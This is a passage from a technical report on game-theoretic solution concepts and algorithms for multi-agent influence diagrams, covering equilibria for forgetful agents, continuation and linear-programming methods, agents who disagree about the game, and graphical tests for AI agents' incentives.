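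An absent-minded agent may face the same choice several times, so it needs an assumption about how those choices are connected. Under evidential decision theory, an agent considering a new action assumes that it also takes that action whenever it is in the same position. Under causal decision theory, it assumes that only its current choice changes.

Suppose a driver passes three identical exits, and only the third leads home. Getting home is worth 6 and anything else is worth 0. If the driver's policy is always to exit, continuing once would lead to the second exit, where the driver would exit and still get 0. Always exiting is therefore a causal equilibrium. But a driver who continued with probability $c$ at every exit would have an expected payoff of $6c^2(1-c)$, which reaches 8/9 at $c = 2/3$, so always exiting isn't an evidential equilibrium.

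For a causal equilibrium, the value of action $a$ at information set $I$ under the profile $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is

$$\sum_{h \in I} \Pr{}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(h)\; EU^i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid h, a),$$

where $h$ is a node in $I$ and the last term is the expected payoff from taking $a$ there and following $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ afterwards. This sum is the partial derivative of the agent's expected utility with respect to the probability of $a$. A causal equilibrium therefore requires only that no small change at any one information set would raise expected utility at first order.

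Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Nicolas Lambert, Adrian Marple and Yoav Shoham proved in 2019 that every finite game has a causal equilibrium. A game with several players may have no evidential equilibrium if one of them is absent-minded. For example, the absent-minded version of matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium, and therefore no evidential one, because the two are the same when each player has only one information set.

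That game does have a causal equilibrium. With a penalty of 2, Bob turns his coin with probability $(3 - \sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.38$ each time he decides, and Alice plays heads with probability about 0.61. Bob's coin is then equally likely to end up heads or tails without a penalty, so Alice is indifferent. Bob expects −0.47, although always turning the coin would give him 0.21. He doesn't switch because he considers changing only one decision at a time. Turning the coin would help if this is his first decision and hurt if it is his second, and the two effects cancel out.

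Causal equilibria are also computationally much easier than evidential ones. One can check a causal equilibrium of a tree in polynomial time by trying each action at each information set. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium with perfect recall. But deciding whether an approximate evidential equilibrium exists is $\Sigma_2^{\text{P}}$-complete, even if each player has only one information set.

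Both kinds of equilibrium always exist when there is only one agent. If each information set has a limited number of actions, the agent can reach an approximate evidential equilibrium by improving one rule at a time, because its expected utility rises at every step. This takes polynomial time for moderate accuracy but may take exponentially many steps for very high accuracy.

The easier conditions can lead to much worse outcomes. If the agent with two switches earns $\lambda$ for putting both up, 1 for putting both down and 0 otherwise, putting both down is a causal and an evidential equilibrium no matter how large $\lambda$ is. Remembering the first switch would let the agent correct its second choice. Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the ratio between an agent's payoff if it remembers everything it once knew and its payoff in the original game. They prove that, for a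 single agent, this ratio is NP-hard to compute or approximate, whether one uses Nash, evidential or causal equilibria.

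## What algorithms work inside a block of mutually dependent decisions?

Solving a game block by block still requires a method for solving each block that contains several decisions. Linear programming solves such a block quickly when it involves two agents with perfect recall and exactly opposite interests. For other blocks, some methods often succeed but are not guaranteed to be fast.

### Converting the block to a tree

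The most direct method is to turn the block into a game tree and give it to a general solver. PyCID, a Python library by Hammond and colleagues, does this as it solves the diagram's subgames, from the smallest up to the whole game. If a subgame has several unsettled decisions that depend on one another, PyCID builds a tree that branches only on those decisions and on what the agents observe when making them, then passes the tree to the solver Gambit.

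The procedure Hammond and colleagues described in 2021 looks for subgame-perfect equilibria in deterministic policies. Later versions of PyCID choose a Gambit solver based on the number of agents. With two agents, they also list equilibria in which the agents randomise. With more than two, they list the deterministic equilibria and look for a randomised equilibrium only if there are none.

Gambit's solvers include linear programming for two-player zero-sum games and a path-following method that uses code by Ben Blum and Christian Shelton. Gambit's version of this method works on a payoff table, so it can't use the independence that a diagram shows. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, by Blum, Shelton and Daphne Koller, describes a version that can use it.

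### Following an equilibrium as bonuses shrink

The continuation method starts from a game with an obvious solution and gradually changes it into the game one wants to solve. Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson developed it for payoff tables and game trees. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random bonus for each action. An agent receives the bonus whenever it takes that action, whatever anybody else does.
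2. Make the bonuses so large that they outweigh the original payoffs. The only equilibrium is then for each agent to take the action with its largest bonus.
3. Multiply all the bonuses by a number $\lambda$, which starts at 1. Change $\lambda$ in small steps and adjust the policies so that they remain an equilibrium of the game with the current bonuses.
4. When $\lambda$ reaches 0, the bonuses are gone and the policies are an equilibrium of the original game.

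Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between a northern and a southern restaurant, and each gets 1 if they meet. Alice also gets a bonus of $2\lambda$ for going north, and Bob gets $3\lambda$ for going south. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that Alice and Bob go north. By going north instead of south, Alice gains $2y - 1 + 2\lambda$ and Bob gains $2x - 1 - 3\lambda$. The path then runs through these stages:

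| $\lambda$ | $x$ (Alice) | $y$ (Bob) | Equilibrium when $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls from 1 to 1/2 | 1 | 0 | |
| stays at 1/2 | falls from 1 to 0 | 0 | |
| falls from 1/2 to −1/3 | 0 | 0 | both go south |
| stays at −1/3 | 0 | rises from 0 to 5/6 | |
| rises from −1/3 to 1/3 | rises from 0 to 1 | falls from 5/6 to 1/6 | both randomise evenly |
| stays at 1/3 | 1 | rises from 1/6 to 1 | |
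| falls from 1/3 | 1 | 1 | both go north |

The search can stop at the first equilibrium, where both go south. If it continues, the bonuses become penalties, and the path bends back and reaches the other two equilibria. For almost every choice of bonuses, a path followed to the end reaches an odd number of equilibria, but not necessarily all of them. Blum, Shelton and Koller prove that deciding whether a MAID has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even if no variable has more than five parents.

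To follow the path, a computer needs an equation that holds all the way along it. In a game where everybody moves once, let $V(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ list what each action would earn its agent if the others followed $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and let $\boldsymbol{b}$ list the bonuses. The profile $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is an equilibrium of the game with bonuses exactly when

$$\boldsymbol{\pi} = R\big(\boldsymbol{\pi} + V(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \lambda \boldsymbol{b}\big),$$

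where $R$ replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list of valid probabilities. If an agent uses only its best actions, adding the payoffs and bonuses raises the numbers for those actions equally and raises no other number by more. $R$ then undoes the change. At each step, the method uses derivatives to find the direction in which the equation stays true, and moves a short way in that direction.

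### Using the graph to calculate the derivatives

The most computationally demanding step is calculating how each action's payoff changes when another agent changes its policy. For action $a$ of one agent and action $a'$ of another, this derivative is the first agent's expected payoff when the two take $a$ and $a'$ and all other agents follow $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. With 45 agents and three actions each, calculating it directly would require summing $3^{43}$ terms, more than $10^{20}$. If the agents are arranged in a ring and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its two neighbours, nine terms are enough.

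In a MAID, an agent may decide more than once. If Alice bets with probability $p$ and later raises with probability $q$, the probability that she does both is $pq$, so her expected payoff is not linear in $p$ and $q$. The sequence form avoids this by using a single variable for the probability of each sequence of an agent's own choices. With perfect recall, there is one variable for each combination of values of the agent's last decision and its parents.

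The derivatives then depend on the joint distribution of a utility variable's parents and two agents' decisions and observations. Standard inference methods for Bayesian networks can calculate these distributions for all pairs of agents together. The time per step is exponential in the diagram's treewidth but, if the treewidth is fixed, polynomial in the number of agents.

The method also gives every sequence a small minimum probability. Otherwise an agent could do anything in contexts that never arise, and the path might split. As the minimum goes to zero, the result approaches a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

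### How the continuation method performed

Blum, Shelton and Koller tested the continuation method on graphical games in which agents with three actions each sat in a ring, on a grid or along a road. It solved games with up to 45 agents, and its errors were at most $10^{-12}$. The approximate algorithm they compared it with had average errors between 0.01 and 0.03 when the payoffs were random. The continuation method was faster than this algorithm on rings of up to about 20 or 30 agents and slower on larger ones. It was much faster on grids, where treewidth grows with the size of the game.

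The tests of the continuation method on MAIDs used two families of games in which all the decisions form a single block. One was a chain of alternating decisions and chance variables, with 2 to 21 agents. The other was a two-stage road game with 2 to 9 agents, each of them a landowner. Each landowner first plans a house or a shop, then gets an unreliable report of a neighbour's plan and decides what to build. Landowners who depart from their original plan incur a penalty. With nine landowners, this game has 26 decision and chance variables, so its tree has about 67 million leaves. The continuation method solved it, while Gambit and the version of the method for game trees needed too much time and memory for the larger games.

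The method can fail because it follows the path in steps, which lets errors build up. One remedy is to change the bonuses slightly so that the current policies satisfy the equation again, but this removes the guarantee that the path leads to an equilibrium. The algorithm sometimes cycled and had to restart with new bonuses. This happened in 29% of the graphical games. Those games needed an average of 2.2 restarts, and some of the largest needed eight or nine.

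The path can be extremely long even if the computer follows it perfectly. With two agents and a bonus on only one action, the method takes the same steps as the Lemke–Howson algorithm, the classic way to solve two-player games. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 2004 that this algorithm takes exponentially many steps on some games. A sparse graph makes each step faster but doesn't limit the number of steps.

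### Two agents with opposite interests

In a zero-sum block with two agents, each agent can look for the policy that guarantees it the highest expected payoff. These two policies together form an equilibrium, so there is no need to follow a path. In a simple poker game, for example, Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability, then bets or folds. If she folds, she pays Bob 1. If she bets, Bob can fold and pay her 1, or call. After a call, Alice wins 2 with a high card and loses 2 with a low one.

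Suppose Alice bets with probability $h$ on a high card and $b$ on a low one. She expects $h + b - 1$ if Bob always folds and $(3h - b - 2)/2$ if he always calls. To find the most she can guarantee, she can solve the linear program

$$\max\, v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \leq h + b - 1, \quad v \leq \tfrac12(3h - b - 2), \quad 0 \leq h, b \leq 1.$$

The solution is $h = 1$, $b = 1/3$ and $v = 1/3$. Alice always bets with a high card and bluffs a third of the time with a low one. In the solution to the corresponding program for Bob, he calls two-thirds of the time.

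If the agents make several decisions, the sequence form keeps the program linear. Let $\boldsymbol{x}$ list the probabilities of Alice's sequences and let the matrix $A$ hold her expected payoffs for each pair of sequences. The program is

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{x}, \boldsymbol{q}}\; q_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\boldsymbol{x} = \boldsymbol{e}, \quad \boldsymbol{x} \geq 0, \quad F^{\top}\boldsymbol{q} \leq A^{\top}\boldsymbol{x}.$$

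The equations $E\boldsymbol{x} = \boldsymbol{e}$ make the probabilities consistent. For example, the probabilities of "bet, then raise" and "bet, then stay" must add up to the probability of "bet". The matrix $F$ records the order of Bob's decisions. Each number in $\boldsymbol{q}$ limits what Alice can guarantee from one of Bob's decision points onwards, and $q_0$ is what she can guarantee in the whole game.

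The program needs perfect recall. The forgetful agent with two switches must put the second switch up with the same probability whether the first is up or down. In the sequence form, this requires two ratios of probabilities to be equal, which isn't a linear condition.

Since 1979, researchers have known how to solve linear programs in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations in the general methods depended on how many digits the input numbers had. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, it depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Koh, Natura and colleagues describe such an algorithm for programs whose constraint matrix has at most two non-zero entries in each row, or at most two in each column, but sequence-form programs usually exceed both limits.

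In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. Finding one was among the two big open problems in optimization, according to Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The algorithm applies to the sequence-form program and to the programs that find correlated equilibria from a payoff table. For a zero-sum block, the worst-case bound on arithmetic operations is now the same whether the payoffs are 1 and −1 or have a thousand digits. However, the sequence-form program has to list the players' sequences and payoffs, so it can still be exponentially larger than the diagram. The algorithm doesn't help find Nash equilibria in two-player games that aren't zero-sum, because that isn't a linear problem.

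OpenAI's other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Kalai discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). The conjecture was that a short walk along the edges connects any two corners of a linear program's feasible region. The simplex method, a common way to solve linear programs, moves along these edges, so on some programs it can't be fast from every starting corner, whatever rule it uses to choose edges.

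### Why best replies can go round in circles

Agents can also try to learn an equilibrium by playing repeatedly. The simplest rule is to choose the best reply to the other agent's last move, but agents who follow it may never settle, like the film star and the robot. Suppose Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Bob pays Alice 3 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing if they differ.

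If both start with heads, Bob switches to tails to avoid paying. Alice follows him to tails, Bob goes back to heads, and Alice follows him again. After four rounds they are back where they started. Each shows heads half the time, although in the only equilibrium each shows heads with probability 1/4. Alice wins 1 per round on average, compared with 3/4 in equilibrium.

The agents never correct this because they look only at the last round. Over a full cycle, Alice would have won 1.5 per round by always showing heads, and Bob would have lost only 0.5 by always showing tails. Each could have gained 0.5 per round with one fixed choice. This gain is the agent's average regret:

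$$\max_{\sigma^i} \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ EU^i(\sigma^i, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}_t) - EU^i(\boldsymbol{\pi}_t) \right].$$

Unlike swap regret, this measure compares the agent's record with just one policy.

In regret matching, a rule by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, the agent computes how much better each action would have done so far than its actual play. It then chooses among the actions that would have done better, with probabilities proportional to those gains. Its average regret after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, whatever the other agents do, so it shrinks to zero.

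In a two-player zero-sum game, this is enough to find an equilibrium. Suppose each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, and Alice's average payoff is $v$. No fixed policy would have earned her more than $v + \varepsilon$ against Bob's average policy, and no fixed policy of Bob's would have held her below $v - \varepsilon$ against her own average policy. If both play their average policies, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating. The guarantee covers only the average policies, and the players' current policies may keep cycling.

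In a game tree, the players must average the probabilities of their sequences, not their decision rules, because a decision rule affects the outcome only when play reaches its information set. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate regret-minimising procedure, such as regret matching, at each information set. With perfect recall, each player's overall regret also shrinks to zero. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a variant to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em almost exactly.

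Low regret guarantees much less when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.1 each for a tie. If both repeatedly play rock, then paper, then scissors, they tie every time and get 0.1 per round. Choosing the same action every round would have earned either player only about 0.03 per round, so neither has any regret. But each could have won every round by choosing the action that beats the other's, so their record of play isn't even a correlated equilibrium. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which only requires that no agent would gain by committing to one fixed policy in advance.

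Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that this limit is hard to avoid. When each agent knows only its own payoffs and adjusts its policy smoothly in response to current play, no adjustment process converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Influencing one agent

When agents learn together in a game with several equilibria, they may settle on a bad one. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies whether guiding one agent can lead the team to a better equilibrium. In its example, two companies share a warehouse, and each can use its robots to save space or to move items quickly. Each gets 9 if both save space and 5 if both choose speed. If they differ, the one that saves space gets 3 and the other gets 6. The two outcomes in which the companies make the same choice are both equilibria.

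If the first company gets a bonus of more than 2 for saving space, it will save space whatever it expects the second company to do, and the second company's best response is then to save space too. The first step of the continuation method uses the same technique, but here the bonus stays in place and only one agent receives it.

The study compares three arrangements: no guidance, a coordinator who guides every agent, and guidance for a single agent. Its relevance graph has a cycle only for the first, and it concludes that agents who learn independently should do better with either kind of guidance. In the warehouse game, however, the graphical test still finds a cycle when the first company receives a signal, because that company's payoff still depends on a choice it can't see. The bonus removes this dependence only if it is large enough, and the graph doesn't show whether it is.

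The relevance graphs also don't show which agent to guide. The researchers picked one by hand and left finding a selection method for future work.

In the experiments, the targeted agent received an extra reward for pursuing a second goal, and a small neural network turned information about that goal into an additional input for the agent's learning algorithm. One task was a simulation in which three agents had to cover three landmarks, and the targeted agent's second goal was to approach a particular one. The other task was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The second goal in Hanabi was to follow a convention that human players use, such as warning a teammate who holds a five, since each colour has only one five.

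With this guidance, independent learners did about as well on the landmark task as agents that trained together, and as well or better in Hanabi. Guiding every agent gave similar scores on the main task, but the agents followed the second goal less well. The extra reward alone, without the neural network, made the targeted agent pursue the second goal, but the team did worse on the main task. In four-player Hanabi, guiding one agent led to higher scores than guiding all or none.

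One experiment did vary which agent was guided, using a landmark task where one agent moved five times as fast as the other two. Guiding a slower agent worked slightly better than guiding the fast one. The researchers suggest that the main difficulty was coordination between the two slower agents.

The study treats the agents' close adherence to the convention in Hanabi as strong evidence that they reached the intended equilibrium. But it didn't test whether any agent could do better by changing its policy, so the agents may have followed the convention without being in equilibrium. The benefit also depended on test conditions being similar to training conditions. When the researchers added noise to the agents' observations only during testing, the guided agents had no clear advantage over unguided agents that shared one neural network.

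## What if the agents disagree about which game they are playing?

The methods so far assume that all the agents know the same diagram and numbers, and that each knows the others know them too. Hammond and colleagues state this assumption and leave it to other researchers to relax. Without it, an agent can't predict the others by solving the game it thinks they are playing, because they may be solving a different one. It has to consider what they believe, including what they believe about its own beliefs.

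### A firm with the wrong numbers

In the hiring game, a job adds 3 to any worker's payoff, and getting a degree subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 4 for a lazy one. Suppose the firm wrongly thinks that a degree subtracts only 2 for a lazy worker, and therefore that any worker would get one if it guaranteed a job. The firm also assumes that the worker sees the game the same way.

The game that the firm imagines has an equilibrium in which hard-working workers always get degrees, lazy workers get them with probability 2/3, and the firm hires degree-holders with probability 2/3 and nobody else. Three-fifths of degree-holders are then hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent about hiring them. A lazy worker's expected payoff from a degree is $\tfrac23 \cdot 3 - 2 = 0$, the same as without one. The game has no equilibrium in which only hard-working workers get degrees, because the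 firm would then hire every degree-holder, so lazy workers would get degrees too.

If the firm follows this policy in the real game, a lazy worker would get $2 - 4 = -2$ from a degree, so he doesn't take one. A hard-working worker gets $2 - 1 = 1$ and takes the degree. Every degree-holder is therefore hard-working, but the firm still rejects a third of them. The worker's expected utility is 0.5 and the firm's is 2/3. These payoffs match no equilibrium of the original game, where both got 1 in the equilibrium with degrees and 0 in those without. A firm that hires often could notice its mistake, because it expects five-sixths of applicants to have degrees and only half do.

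The imagined game also has an equilibrium in which nobody gets a degree and the firm rejects everybody. If the firm follows this equilibrium, the outcome depends on whether the worker knows how the firm sees the game. A worker who knows this and expects to be rejected goes without a degree, and the outcome is the same as in the original equilibrium without degrees. A worker who thinks the firm knows the true costs may instead expect the equilibrium with degrees. Hard-working workers then pay for degrees but get no jobs, so the worker's expected utility is −0.5.

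### Networks of influence diagrams

*Networks of Influence Diagrams*, by Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer, represents each view of the game as a separate MAID. (They call these MAIDs "blocks", but this report calls them "models" to avoid confusion with the blocks of a relevance graph.) Each model has extra chance variables that describe which model an agent thinks somebody is using to make a decision. An arrow from one model to another means somebody in the first thinks a decision-maker may be using the second.

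These arrows can form a cycle. For example, Bob may think that Alice is using a second model, in which Alice thinks that Bob is using the first. Two models are then enough to represent an endless chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

An agent can also use a model other than the one that describes its real situation. The solution therefore gives two decision rules for each decision in each model. The best-response rule is what the agent should do, given what it expects from the others. The actually played rule is what it will do, and is what others expect if they think it is using that model. Write $\theta_K$ and $\phi_K$ for these two rules in model $K$, and $m_L$ for the probability that the agent uses model $L$ to decide. If these probabilities are fixed, then

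$$\phi_K = m_K\,\theta_K + \sum_{L \neq K} m_L\,\phi_L.$$

The hiring game needs two models, one with the true costs and one with the costs the firm assumes. Suppose the firm always uses its own model and follows the equilibrium in which it randomises. It then actually hires two-thirds of degree-holders, but its best response in the true model is to hire them all, which would raise its payoff from 2/3 to 1. If it used its own model only 30% of the time and the true model otherwise, it would hire a degree-holder with probability $0.7 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot \tfrac23 = 0.9$.

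An agent may foresee its own mistakes. In one of Gal and Pfeffer's examples, a toothpaste company decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Advertising raises the probability of high sales to 0.7, but the managers will then believe it is 0.9. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that a company which foresees this shouldn't advertise. Their numbers don't support that, because after advertising, increased production is worth $0.7 \cdot 70 - 0.3 \cdot 70 = 28$ and normal production only 23, so the managers choose correctly despite their overconfidence. The conclusion would hold if increasing production before a quarter of low sales lost 120 instead of 70. The managers would still increase production, which would then be worth only 13, less than the 15 from not advertising.

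### Turning a network into one diagram

Gal and Pfeffer solve a network by converting it into a single MAID:

1. Copy every model into one diagram. Make a separate copy for each agent of every variable downstream of a decision, because agents may disagree about what the decision will be.
2. For each decision in each model, add a decision variable for the owner's best response.
3. For each agent, add a chance variable for the action that the agent expects at that decision.
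4. Let the variables that say which model is in use act as switches. If the owner is using the current model, the expected action is a copy of the owner's action there. Otherwise it is a copy of the action in the other model.
5. Find a Nash equilibrium of the whole diagram and read off both kinds of rule.

The diagram now represents the agents' disagreement. The costs the firm wrongly assumes and the true costs belong to different variables, so a single set of numbers can describe both.

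The conversion creates a directed cycle only if an agent's models of itself are circular, as when Bob's decision in one model copies his decision in a second, and his decision in the second copies his decision in the first. Gal and Pfeffer rule out such circular models.

Their definition of utility needs a small correction. It adds up an agent's payoffs over the whole diagram, so an agent could distort its choice in one model to improve its payoff in another. We can prevent this by treating each agent in each model as a separate player whose utility is only its payoff in that model. The standard existence theorem then guarantees a behavioural equilibrium if there are finitely many models and each of these players has sufficient recall.

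The size of the converted diagram is at most the size of a model times the number of models and agents. Networks can also represent any Bayesian game, the usual economic model of private information, in which each agent has a "type" that covers everything it knows and believes. The network is never much larger than the Bayesian game and may be exponentially smaller.

Gal and Pfeffer tested a network on repeated games of rock, paper, scissors. Suppose a program that studies past moves predicts that Alice will play rock. Bob can beat that with paper, Alice can anticipate this and play scissors, Bob can anticipate that and play rock, and Alice can then play paper. Another round of reasoning would bring Alice back to rock, so the network needed only three models of her. It learned during play how likely she was to be using each one. The network beat ten leading programs from a competition, but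 Gal and Pfeffer had limited those programs to the last 100 rounds and stopped the competition's winner from playing randomly when it was losing.

### Incomplete-information MAIDs

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes agents' beliefs more directly. An incomplete-information MAID has a set $\mathbf{S}$ of subjective models, one of which, $S^*$, is correct. Each model $S$ consists of a MAID and, for every agent $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ over the models in $\mathbf{S}$. The beliefs must be coherent, meaning that each agent is certain of what its own beliefs are.

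For the hiring game, let $S_W$ be the true model and $S_F$ the one with the firm's costs. In $S_W$, the worker is certain of $S_W$ and the firm is certain of $S_F$. In $S_F$, both are certain of $S_F$.

Game theorists usually assume that agents' beliefs come from a common prior, a single distribution that each agent has updated on its own information. Such a prior $p$ would have to satisfy

$$p(S') = \sum_{S \in \mathbf{S}} p(S)\, P_i^S(S')$$

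for every agent $i$ and every model $S'$. The firm is certain of $S_F$ in both models, so this gives $p(S_W) = 0$. The prior would rule out the true model. Foxabbott and colleagues drop the assumption. They describe Gal and Pfeffer's networks as depending on it, but Gal and Pfeffer drop it too and give an example in which two baseball managers disagree about a runner's speed.

Other formalisms handle disagreement in more restricted ways. In the causal Bayesian games of *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), players agree on which diagrams are possible and disagree only about their probabilities. These games also allow no causal path between different agents' decisions, which excludes the hiring game. Interactive influence diagrams take one agent's point of view and include a variable for that agent's possible models of another agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*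 (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) notes that the number of possibilities quickly becomes unmanageable.

### Why Nash equilibrium may predict badly here

A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium of an incomplete-information MAID if each agent's policy maximises its expected utility according to its own beliefs,

$$\sum_{S \in \mathbf{S}} P_i^{S^*}(S)\; EU_S^i(\boldsymbol{\pi}).$$

Foxabbott and colleagues doubt that this is a good prediction. Each agent must respond well to the others' policies, but those policies need not make sense given what the agent thinks the others believe. In their running example, an AI system misunderstands an evaluation. It believes that the human evaluator is acting at random, although a rational evaluator with the beliefs it attributes to the human would not do so.

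Under the definition, an agent has one rule for each combination of observations and available actions, whichever model is correct. In the hiring game, the worker knows his or her temperament in both models, so the same rule applies in both, and the firm must respond to the worker's real policy. The firm is right about its own payoffs, so its best replies are the same as before. The equilibria are therefore exactly those of the original game, despite the firm's mistake. In the equilibrium with degrees, the firm expects lazy workers to turn down a degree that it thinks would bring them $3 - 2 = 1$.

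Foxabbott and colleagues also define a version for game trees, in which an agent's strategy can depend on its beliefs. The worker that the firm imagines has a separate strategy, but Nash equilibrium requires only the real worker to act sensibly. For example, the firm may imagine that only lazy workers get degrees, in which case it hires everyone without one. The real worker then never gets a degree and always gets the job, with a payoff of 3, while the firm expects a payoff of 1 but gets −0.5. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent, but their proof matches the rules only for beliefs that agents really hold. In this game, the two versions have different equilibria.

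A Bayesian equilibrium is stricter because agents must act rationally under every belief that appears in the game. Even the imagined worker must act rationally, so the firm has to follow an equilibrium of the game it imagines. The outcome with payoffs of 0.5 and 2/3 comes from a Bayesian equilibrium.

Foxabbott and colleagues propose a different solution for agents who reason only to a fixed depth. They assume how agents behave at the deepest level, then find the best reply to that behaviour, the best reply to that reply, and so on up to the real agents. Suppose the firm thinks the worker expects it to hire everyone with a degree and no one else. The firm then expects everyone to get a degree, so it rejects degree-holders, and a worker who foresees this doesn't get one.

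The procedure doesn't determine what the firm does next. The firm thought everybody would have a degree, so its expected payoff from hiring somebody without one is undefined. Foxabbott and colleagues require agents to consider every context possible in at least one model, but a context can still have probability zero under the policies the agent predicts. If the firm rejects applicants without degrees, the outcome matches the original equilibrium without degrees. If it hires them, the payoffs are 3 and −0.5. The result also depends on the assumption at the deepest level, which the method doesn't justify.

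### When an equilibrium exists without a common prior

Nash's argument applies even when agents disagree about probabilities, provided the game has finitely many models and we treat each agent as a separate player for each belief it might hold. The game therefore has an equilibrium in mixed policies, and players with perfect recall can convert these into behavioural policies. The chain of agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs can still be infinite.

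Foxabbott and colleagues state that an incomplete-information MAID has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies if it has finitely many models, every variable has finitely many values, and agents have perfect recall in each model. The last condition is too weak, because an agent may not know which model is correct. Suppose Alice and Bob think two models are equally likely. In both, Bob sees a switch and goes left or right, while Alice plays heads or tails.

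- In the first model, Bob sets the switch himself. If he puts it up, he gets 4 for going left and loses 4 if Alice plays heads. If he puts it down, he gets 0.
- In the second, the switch is always up. Bob loses 2, but gets 4 if Alice plays heads and he goes right.

Alice's payoff is the opposite of Bob's. Bob has perfect recall in each model, but when he sees the switch up, the definition gives him the same rule in both. Whether he should go left depends on how often he puts the switch up, and whether he should put it up depends on how often he goes left. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that he puts the switch up and that he goes left when it is up, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that Alice plays heads. His expected payoff is

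$$2xy - 2\alpha x - 2\alpha y + 2\alpha - 1,$$

which is the same as in the version of matching pennies where he forgets what he submitted. That game has no behavioural equilibrium, so this one has none either. The theorem holds if agents can always recall which decisions they have already made, and what they saw and did at each, without knowing which model is correct.

When there are infinitely many possible beliefs, an equilibrium can fail to exist for a different reason. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) studies games in which each player has a type $t_i$ and moves once. Such a game has a Bayesian equilibrium if the set of actions is closed and bounded, payoffs are continuous in the actions and bounded for each type, and a suitable reference distribution $\nu$ exists. Under $\nu$, all the types and the unknown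 state of the game must be independent, and every event that some type considers possible must have positive probability.

The proof replaces the players' conflicting beliefs with $\nu$ and adjusts their payoffs to compensate. If $\eta_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$ is the probability that player $i$ gives to the unknown state and the others' types, written together as $t_{-i}$, and there are countably many possibilities, the new payoff is

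$$\tilde u_i(a,t) = u_i(a,t)\,\frac{\eta_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)}{\nu(t_{-i})}.$$

Rescaling payoffs converts a game whose players have different priors into one with a common prior $\nu$. If a player thinks an event is twice as likely as it is under $\nu$, doubling that player's payoffs in the event leaves each type's best actions unchanged. Existing theorems then apply to the new game. Antos and Pfeffer warn in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* that finding an equilibrium can still take more computation without a common prior.

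A suitable $\nu$ always exists when there are countably many types, because it can give every type positive probability, but it may not exist when there are uncountably many. In a 2014 example by Ziv Hellman, each of two players has two actions and uncountably many types. Each type is certain of the payoffs and the other player's type, and at most two types of one player are certain of the same type of the other. A suitable $\nu$ would therefore have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many types, which is impossible. Kojevnikov and Song report that this game doesn't even have an approximate Bayesian equilibrium.

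## What can these methods establish about incentives among AI agents?

AI safety researchers want to use a diagram of an AI system and its surroundings to determine what the system has reason to influence, find out or conceal. If a single agent makes a single decision, simple tests on the arrows answer some of these questions. With several agents, the answer often depends on which equilibrium they play, and the arrows don't show that.

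### Incentives of a single agent

Tom Everitt and colleagues published tests in 2021 for two kinds of incentive, which Hammond and colleagues restate:

- An agent has a response incentive on a variable $X$ if every optimal policy lets $X$ affect the decision. To test for one, delete the information edges that the agent can ignore, then look for a directed path from $X$ to the decision.
- An agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if it can change its expected payoff by way of $X$. The test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to one of the agent's utility variables.

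The graphical tests for incentives, like the test for strategic relevance, are sound and complete. A missing path therefore rules an incentive out, while a path shows only that one is possible. Hammond and colleagues print the condition for deleting edges backwards, so applying it as written would delete the useful edges.

Hammond and colleagues apply both tests to an assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it doesn't know. They treat every earlier move as settled, which leaves the robot with one decision. The robot has seen the human's latest action, which depends on the human's preferences, so the graph allows a response incentive on those preferences, as the robot's designers would want. The graph also allows an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world.

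However, treating the human's moves as settled assumes that the robot knows how the human chooses actions. Without that knowledge, it cannot infer preferences from an action. If the human acts without regard to those preferences, the robot can learn nothing about them from the human's actions. A human who expects the robot to draw inferences may also choose actions partly to inform it.

### What changes with several agents

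The same difficulty appears in the hiring game. If we hold the firm's decision rule fixed, the path $D_W \to D_F \to U_W$ allows the worker an instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision. Whether the worker has that incentive depends on the equilibrium, even though the diagram and the numbers stay the same. In the equilibrium where the hard-working get degrees, a hard-working worker has the incentive because a degree gets them the job and raises their payoff from 0 to 2. In the equilibrium where nobody gets a degree and the firm would reject everybody, a degree can't affect the decision and lowers the worker's payoff by 1.

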